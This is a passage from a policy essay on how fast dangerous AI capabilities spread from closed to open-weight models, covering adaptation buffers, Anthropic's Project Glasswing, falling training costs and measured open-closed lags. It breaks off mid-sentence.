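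Both camps argue that if the United States stopped releasing open models, other countries would supply the world. That is plausible for now. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open models are already Chinese, and R Street expects developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi to use whatever is available while Washington decides. An American ban would then do little to keep capable weights from criminals. But the argument depends on China, and R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. R Street sees this as another reason to build American open models, which might become the only ones that neither government controls. If China did hold back its best models, though, an American restriction could start to work, and supporters of open release would have to show that its benefits outweigh the danger.

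## The case for preparing for a spread that cannot be stopped

The third view is that controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't prevent it. People who hold this view may support a restriction because it gives society time to prepare. They object to treating it as the solution, because a society that uses the time only to protect the model will be no safer once the capability spreads.

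### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) replies to Hendrycks and colleagues. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with them that terrorists could use advanced models to cause a catastrophe. But she thinks that trying to keep such models from terrorists indefinitely would fail, and would greatly restrict everyone else's freedom.

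Governments can track and regulate the current frontier models because few companies can afford to train them. A rule meant to stop terrorists is harder to enforce, since a model that can help a novice make smallpox stays just as dangerous after better models appear, and the access effect lets more developers reach that level of ability every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

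Toner imagines a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She doesn't extend this argument to rules aimed at frontier AI. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they may limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in the largest training clusters.

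Toner wants societies to make the most of *adaptation buffers* instead of seeking permanent control. An adaptation buffer is her term for the time between a clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. It can be longer or shorter than the lag. Suppose an open-weight model acquires a capability twelve months after a closed one. If forecasts give clear warning four months before the closed model appears, defenders have sixteen months to prepare. If nobody notices the capability until the closed model has been in use for five months, defenders have seven. Better forecasting can add preparation time without restricting anybody, and Toner supports it alongside modest delays to open release. She thinks the buffer for known pathogens had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create them.

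For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For pandemics, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Very little of this work involves controlling an AI model. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these suggestions only as sketches.

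Toner also suspects that much of the dispute comes from poor explanation. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues do mean indefinite control, but when she presses other advocates of nonproliferation, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare. That is close to her own position, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about where to focus effort.

### Between a capability and a harm

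Bernardi and colleagues call measures such as refusal training and staged release *capability-modifying*, because they change what developers build or who can get it. *Adaptation* takes the capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. The distinction comes from climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions and also adjust to the warming that happens anyway.

In the framework, somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has a wider impact. Adaptation can intervene before the use, the initial harm or the wider impact. The framework's running example is a criminal who tries to steal secrets from a company, such as an arms manufacturer, by using a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to their targets.

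*Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' names and contact details, and a credible threat of prosecution may deter the criminal. *Defense* lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. The company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious email, and limit the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. *Remedy* limits the damage after the criminal has the files and sells them to a foreign government that wants to copy a weapon. The company can plant misleading documents among the real ones in advance, and its government can discourage employees with the necessary know-how from working for the buyer. These measures work the same way whichever model the criminal used.

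The gains from avoidance, defense and remedy also multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000, for an expected loss of $10 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success reduces the loss to $1.25 million. In practice, criminals would change their methods, so the gain would probably be smaller. And if a single success would cause a catastrophe that nobody could repair, remedy would not help, and only avoidance and defense could reduce the risk.

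A society needs what Bernardi and colleagues call *resilience*, the capacity to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They expect AI to behave like earlier technologies that people learned to live with. If it does, they argue, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

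A summary of the essay by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) lists four groups of measures. Some protect democratic institutions and civil society, some build the technical and policy skills that defenses require, some help however AI develops, and some make sense only if AI stays under human control. Measures that help however AI develops are the easiest to justify. For example, a hospital's backup generator is worth having even if no AI-assisted attack happens.

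The essay's 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes the drawbacks of restricting AI instead. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite the natural bottleneck of enriched uranium. Restricting AI would also make safety depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience relies on many defenses, so the failure of any one matters less.

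### Project Glasswing

The most direct way to use a delay is to give defenders the new model before anyone else. Anthropic has tried this on a large scale with Mythos, whose restricted release began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that others would soon have similar models. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

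The partners' job was to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including many in the power, water and health care sectors. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

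By August, Anthropic's business customers could use a successor, Mythos 5, to scan their code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that they received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but no direct access to the model, so they couldn't ask it to write an attack. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a larger program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals and lists Mythos 5.1 among the available models.

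The partners quickly found more flaws than developers could easily repair. By 22 May they had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, which maintains Firefox itself, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, moved more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to such projects and that they had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so a low number of patches was to be expected.

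The share of reported flaws with known patches was still low in November. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects and 629 known patches, or about 12%. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, reports only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the dashboard, against 37,966 findings in total. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because nobody had yet told them about most of those findings.

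The ledger may also be out of date. Garrity counted only 15 new fixes there between September and November, but the dashboard's total rose by about 200 over the same period, from the 421 reported in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Even by the dashboard's higher count, seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch, and a patch protects only the users who install it.

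Much of the delay comes from checking. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and its reviewers had checked about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the checking to people who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 34, and 19 of those did not describe a vulnerability, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

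Nobody has shown how many attacks Glasswing has prevented. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust results it won't release in detail. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but withholding them makes its partners' results hard to check. When it launched a wider support program for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the work so far had not reduced cyber risk enough.

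### Where preparation may fall short

Software is well suited to preparation, because one patch can protect millions of machines at almost no extra cost. Some other threats may have no defense that a society can afford. Toner concedes that preparation might not prevent catastrophic attacks, but still prefers it to clamping down on access. Her preference is least convincing where no realistic delay would allow enough time to develop a defense. Even an imperfect restriction would then be worth something, because delaying an attack keeps people alive in the meantime. Supporters of preparation can reply that few threats are that hopeless. In a pandemic, for example, protective equipment and early detection would save lives even before there was a vaccine.

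Toner also leaves loss of control out of her argument. People have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that they could adapt to such machines in time.

Slow institutions are a problem even where good defenses exist. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood, and AI is changing faster than tobacco did. The main objection the Knight sequel considers, according to Downes, is that many more people and organizations have to act and spend money to build resilience than to enforce nonproliferation. An export rule for chips binds a limited number of companies, but every hospital and water utility has to secure its own computers. The sequel also acknowledges slow federal policymaking as an obstacle.

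On the other hand, these actors don't all have to wait for one another. A town can protect its water system without a treaty, and it benefits even if the next town does nothing. But a small utility may lack the money or staff to do this, and a warning from an AI company won't provide them.

A shorter lag leaves less time to prepare, and there may be no time at all. If somebody discovers a technique that makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking, everyone who has the weights can use it immediately. Toner lists this among the ways her strategy could fail, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years amid economic and political turmoil.

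One answer is to rely less on specific warnings. In its May update, Anthropic advised network operators to require more than a password at login and to keep thorough logs, which helps even when a particular patch doesn't arrive in time. Another is to use stronger closed models to defend against weaker open ones, which Toner thinks can work to some extent in some cases. Glasswing's experience suggests that this works better when the model also helps to check and repair the flaws it finds, as some partners' models now do, because volunteers don't have more time to fix flaws when a model finds them faster.

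Early access also favors organizations that are already powerful. Several of Glasswing's launch partners are among the richest companies in the world, and they could look for their own weaknesses months before a small firm could. Anthropic defends this by saying it chose organizations that many others depend on. For most of those it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Repairing a flaw in Linux protects people who have never heard of Glasswing, but it doesn't protect software written specifically for a small hospital.

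Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Admitting them would make the program fairer, but each one given direct access creates another opportunity for an insider or intruder to misuse the model. Giving customers only the results reduces that danger, but they still depend on a service that the developer can withdraw or a government can suspend, as one did with Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. That would remove the suspicion that a company picks defenders to suit its business, but the new body would still have to decide who gets the model first.

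## What it costs to build a model of a given ability

Defenders' preparation time depends partly on how soon other developers can afford to build what the leaders have already built. The most expensive training runs cost more every year, which keeps most organizations away from the frontier, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Both trends occur because engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each dollar. This lets a small developer reach an old level cheaply and gives the leaders a reason to spend even more on the next level.

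### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a short model. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing for a training run. The price performance of hardware, *f*ₕ, determines how many operations the money buys, which is the compute budget *b*:

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

The efficiency of the training algorithms, *f*ₐ, determines how much performance *p* those operations produce:

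*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*)

Together these give *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is something people can use the model for, such as solving coding problems, and it can appear quite suddenly as performance rises.

Chips and algorithms both improve, so *f*ₕ and *f*ₐ rise over time. This produces the performance effect (more performance for the same money) and the access effect (the same performance for less money). For example, training a program to recognize the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of nearly four per year.

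Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of developer as the cost of reaching a given capability falls: a large investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary developer that spends a moderate amount, and an individual or academic group that spends very little. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". The large investor can do so after one round of improvements, the secondary developer after another, and the individual or academic group eventually. By then, the same improvements have taken the large investor well beyond X. If this is right, most dangerous capabilities will appear first at a few large developers, which gives everyone else some warning.

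The example assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit from new methods at the same time, and that nobody uses anyone else's model. But the large investors have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. They also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips. Each developer therefore has its own *f*ₐ and *f*ₕ, and a follower has to rediscover a method, wait for it to leak, or hire somebody who knows it.

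Performance ceilings help followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more now barely improves them. A ceiling can also be practical. If a content filter already catches most harmful phrases, a better language model would hardly improve it. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping them, while the access effect keeps bringing others closer. But even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot where one side wins at the other's expense, as in stock trading or a lawsuit.

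Some dangerous capabilities could appear first outside the large developers, because some specialized tools may never require a frontier budget. Training the protein predictor AlphaFold, for example, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 required.

### What the leaders spend

The cost of a frontier model depends heavily on what one counts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value the chips lost during a model's final training run and adds the cost of electricity. By that method, GPT-4 cost $40 million. Buying the hardware cost far more, about $800 million, because the chips kept most of their value after the training run. The lower figure is better for judging whether a model was worth training, and the higher one for judging who could have bought the equipment. Renting the hardware typically costs about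 twice the lower figure.

Neither number includes researchers' pay. For four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more detail, including GPT-4, pay and shares for staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost, and energy only 2% to 6%.

From 2016 to the end of 2023, the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year across 41 frontier models, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the industry, put the growth at 3.5 times per year in November 2026. This is consistent with its estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020 and that performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49 times per year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49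 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times per year.

However, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database rose only tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, roughly doubling each year. That figure covers only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate, and developers now disclose so little that it may leave out the most expensive ones. The true growth rate could reasonably be anywhere from 2 to 3.5 times a year.

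The growth in total spending on computing is even clearer. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending is growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These totals include the computers that serve customers, so they are far larger than the cost of training any one model.

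Such growth can't last indefinitely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year, so training runs that grow fivefold per year take a rising share of the supply. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and expects that a much faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes.

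### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Better chips alone reduce the cost of a given amount of computation by about a third each year, but the improvement is uneven. The amount of computation a dollar buys hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Algorithms matter more, but their contribution is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 per year. Amodei's guess in 2025 was about 4, and a study of falling prices gave about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Combined with a typical hardware gain of 1.4, a factor of 2.8 cuts the cost of a fixed ability to about a quarter each year.

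*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher overall estimate, that the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 200. For each of a series of scores, the paper tracks the smallest training run that had reached it so far. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 per year (the median across scores) or 60 (a weighted average). In one comparison, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family outperformed a larger one released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

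*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used much the same method and got estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but called the approach quite unreliable. Newer developers may train their models specifically for popular benchmarks, and newer models often use more computation to produce each answer, so higher running costs can offset the savings from a smaller training run. Some small models also learned from stronger ones. Followers can acquire abilities this way, so it belongs in a study of how abilities spread, but it means that the factor of 20 combines more efficient training with copying.

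Small developers may also gain less than these averages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that the most important innovations help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms over ten years. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is very small by present standards, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would have provided over the same decade. Most of the progress at large scale came from adopting the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

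### Searching for what works

A developer uses most of its research compute before the final training run, to test ideas at small scale, generate training data, and train models it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5.

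A company that already knows which ideas work can avoid spending part of the other $4.5 billion. If it knew everything OpenAI had learned, it could in principle produce the same models with a tenth of the money. Some of that knowledge spreads through published papers, rumors and people changing jobs, and engineers can infer more by studying how a rival's model behaves. Even learning that something is possible helps, because a company can then commit its resources to one approach instead of spreading them over many.

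In one such case, academics built RoseTTAFold, an imitation of the protein predictor AlphaFold 2, within seven months, knowing only its general design. Their model scored 80% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half the computation. Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, and several other companies had their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumor that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method.

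Developers clearly value such knowledge. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details it removed could help its rivals move faster.

If followers do skip much of the search, final runs should make up a larger share of their research computing. Denain and Wu checked this using spending figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed before going public. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits the prediction, but its share falls to 12.2% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three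 companies are too few to establish how much searching a follower avoids, but the figures do show that followers still do a good deal of their own.

The distinction helps explain DeepSeek-R1's low reported cost, which startled investors in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Denain and Wu assume that Chinese developers rent chips for $1.50 to $3 an hour and usually get 15% to 35% of the chips' maximum speed during training. On those assumptions, R1's training computation would cost roughly $5 million to $22 million.

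That range leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs. If final runs took about the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as they did at the other three companies, its research computing would have cost four to ten times as much in total. DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI had made a reasoning model work. R1 was still a large gain in efficiency, but a newcomer with $22 million and no experience could not have expected to build it. Epoch AI considers many of the claims about how cheap R1 was overstated.

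### How long a smaller budget delays a developer

A rough calculation connects these trends to the lag. Suppose for illustration that a model with some new ability costs $500 million to train, and that the cost of matching it falls fourfold each year. After *t* years the cost is $500 million divided by 4ᵗ, so it reaches $5 million after ln(100)/ln(4) ≈ 3.3 years. A hobbyist with $5,000 would wait about 8.3 years, and probably longer if algorithms improve more slowly at small scale.

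Now consider a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's budget, and suppose that both budgets grow 2.4 times per year. When the leader spends *S* dollars on a new model, the follower has *S*/10. After *L* years, matching that model costs *S*/4ᴸ, and the follower's budget has grown to 2.4ᴸ × *S*/10. The follower can afford the model when these are equal:

(4 × 2.4)ᴸ = 10, so *L* = ln(10)/ln(9.6) ≈ 1.02 years

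The leader has moved on by then, so the follower stays about a year behind.

Suppose that measurements show a lag of only four months. In a third of a year, falling costs and a growing budget make up for a factor of 9.6^(1/3), or about 2.1. The follower started with a tenfold disadvantage, so something else has to account for the remaining factor of 10/2.1, or nearly five, which might be skipping the search for what works, distillation or better engineering. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

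| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed ability | Yearly growth of both budgets | Leader's budget relative to follower's | Predicted lag | Extra gain needed for a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.4× | 10× | 12 months | 4.7× |
| 4× | 3.5× | 10× | 10 months | 4.1× |
| 4× | none | 10× | 20 months | 6.3× |
| 30× | 2.4× | 10× | 6 months | 2.4× |
| 4× | 2.4× | 3× | 6 months | 1.4× |

If budgets stopped growing, the predicted lag would get longer, because only falling costs would help the follower catch up. The fourth row combines the catch-up estimate of 20 with improving chips. This leaves much less to explain, but partly because the estimate already includes some copying.

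The size of the budget gap matters just as much, and outsiders usually know a company's total spending better than its spending on final runs. If a follower used 22.6% of its research computing for final runs and the leader used 9.6%, a tenfold gap in total spending would mean only about a fourfold gap in spending on final runs. That alone would account for about half of the unexplained factor of five.

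The measured lag may understate the true one. Researchers usually count from the day a model becomes public, but its developer may have had it for months. If the leader finished its model four months before release, the true lag is eight months and the unexplained factor falls to about 2.2. Benchmark scores can also make a follower look closer than it is, if it trained its model for the benchmarks and the model does worse on other work.

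The calculation also assumes that training costs fall at the same rate for everyone, which may be getting less true. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that work done by AI has already made AI research about twice as fast. If the leaders get this speedup from models that nobody else can use, their costs will fall faster than their followers'. The lag could then grow even while measured efficiency improves quickly.

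### Whether better ideas can replace computing power

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. The question was practical because Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A smaller developer might invent better methods, but Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster, because they have more computing power for experiments and can pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws (formulas that relate training compute to performance) and reasoning models also all came from Google or OpenAI. Still, scarce computing power gives smaller developers a reason to try risky ideas that save computation, and a failed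 idea wastes less of it for them because their training runs are smaller. DeepSeek, for instance, developed efficient techniques that attracted wide attention.

Copying a method is easier than inventing it, but a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept working. Leaders can also copy, especially from developers that publish their weights and methods, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. Epoch AI doubts that this exchange of ideas gives smaller developers anything close to a tenfold advantage.

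Epoch AI gives more weight to distillation, which it guesses could make a follower's computing several times more effective. That is close to the missing factor of five, but both numbers are very rough, so the match isn't strong evidence. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't fully make up the difference at the frontier, but it doesn't rule this out, especially if somebody finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

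Much then depends on whether the gap in computing power stays tenfold. Epoch AI thinks this gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, which may be why the gap in ability has not either. It thinks the computing gap is unlikely to shrink much within two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centers while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold Chinese companies back. Later, China may produce better chips of its own.

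### Diminishing returns

A follower could also catch up because additional spending stops helping the leaders much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen under the current way of training models. Their measure is *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They use a standard scaling law in which loss *L* depends on effective training compute *C*, the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms:

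*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computation can get below. The first term shrinks as *C* grows, but each halving takes nearly 90 times as much computation.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader that multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Each year, better chips multiply the effective compute of both by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. If the two start with the same budget, the leader's advantage in loss grows for about 3.3 years, then slowly shrinks as both approach the lowest possible loss. With these numbers, the gap is still about 44% of its maximum after ten years and about 6% after twenty.

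The meek developer's lag in years grows even as the gap in loss shrinks. Its effective compute grows 3.92 times per year and the leader's about 14 times, so it reaches the leader's year-10 level in about year 19. The model supports both the pessimistic claim that small developers are falling further behind in years and the optimistic claim that the difference matters less and less.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their data on training are inconclusive. When they used a model's size as a proxy for its training compute, the gap in benchmark scores appeared to stay constant or even grow. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to models that learn by reinforcement or from their own output, because such models can learn skills that predicting human text would never require.

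The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen faster, which complicates the argument further. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 after pretraining, the text-prediction stage. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the scaling law, loss should fall more slowly over time if effective compute grows steadily.

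Faster growth in spending, better algorithms or both could explain the change. The cause matters to followers because they may get a better algorithm through a leak but can't get a larger data center that way. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI, which had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, part of the acceleration was a one-time recovery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that changes in how models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

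Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to ability once companies rely heavily on later stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A follower could therefore match a leader's loss and still have a much less useful model.

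*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, narrows the original claim. It proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, provided that performance never falls as compute rises. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete, the leader may stay ahead forever. The same ability can look different on the two kinds of measure. For example, if two models answer 99% and 99.9% of questions correctly, their scores are less than one percentage point apart, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes.

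Which measure matters for risk depends on the threat. Helping a novice make smallpox, Toner's example, takes a fixed level of ability, so the leaders' advantage won't keep that ability from spreading. In computer security, attackers and defenders compete with each other, so a better model may stay valuable even after weaker models have become very good.

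## How far followers trail the frontier

Falling costs suggest that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' budget should trail them by about a year. Researchers can check this by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests and comparing when they reach the same scores. Their estimates of the lag for 2026 range from six weeks to ten months. The estimates differ partly because open models are closer to the frontier on some tasks than on others, but much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the lag and which tests they use.

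### What a lag measures

A *backward-looking* lag is the time since the best closed model was only as good as the best open one is now. A *forward-looking* lag is the time until an open model matches a particular closed one. Most published figures are backward-looking, because anyone can calculate them from existing scores. But defenders who want to know when everyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos need the forward-looking lag, which they can't measure until an open model matches it.

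The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ greatly after a sudden advance. If closed models made a year's normal progress overnight, the backward-looking lag would be the same the next morning, because the best open model would still match the same closed model as before. But the forward-looking lag could have grown by as much as a year. Averages of past catch-up times don't reflect such an advance at first, because they can't include closed models that no open model has matched yet.

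Deciding which closed model an open one has matched also takes judgment. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, which it narrowly passed, and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which it didn't match. Drawing a straight line between the two closed models' scores over time gives a lag of just under seven months.

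Researchers can report the gap in points instead. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a gap of seven points is about six months of frontier progress. A sudden advance widens the gap in points immediately.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest when a strong open model has just come out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. AISI compares release dates, so it records the lag near its shortest, while Epoch AI's 2026 figure averages over every day. Anyone who needs the weights may have to wait a little longer, as they did for Kimi K3.

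### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It plotted each group's record ECI scores over time and measured the months between the two lines. The lag had varied a lot and disappeared once, in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It returned that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

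Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from January to May 2026 and got an average of four months, with an average gap of 8 points. It used a generous rule for catching up, counting an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated resamples of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months, closer to the seven months that a gap of 8 points would suggest.

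The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the methods differ and the earlier confidence interval includes both numbers. Epoch AI has also estimated that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. This lag is longer partly because Chinese developers were further behind in the period up to 2024, when Meta published many of the strongest open models.

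The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

CAISI adapted its method from the statistics of school exams. It assigns each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

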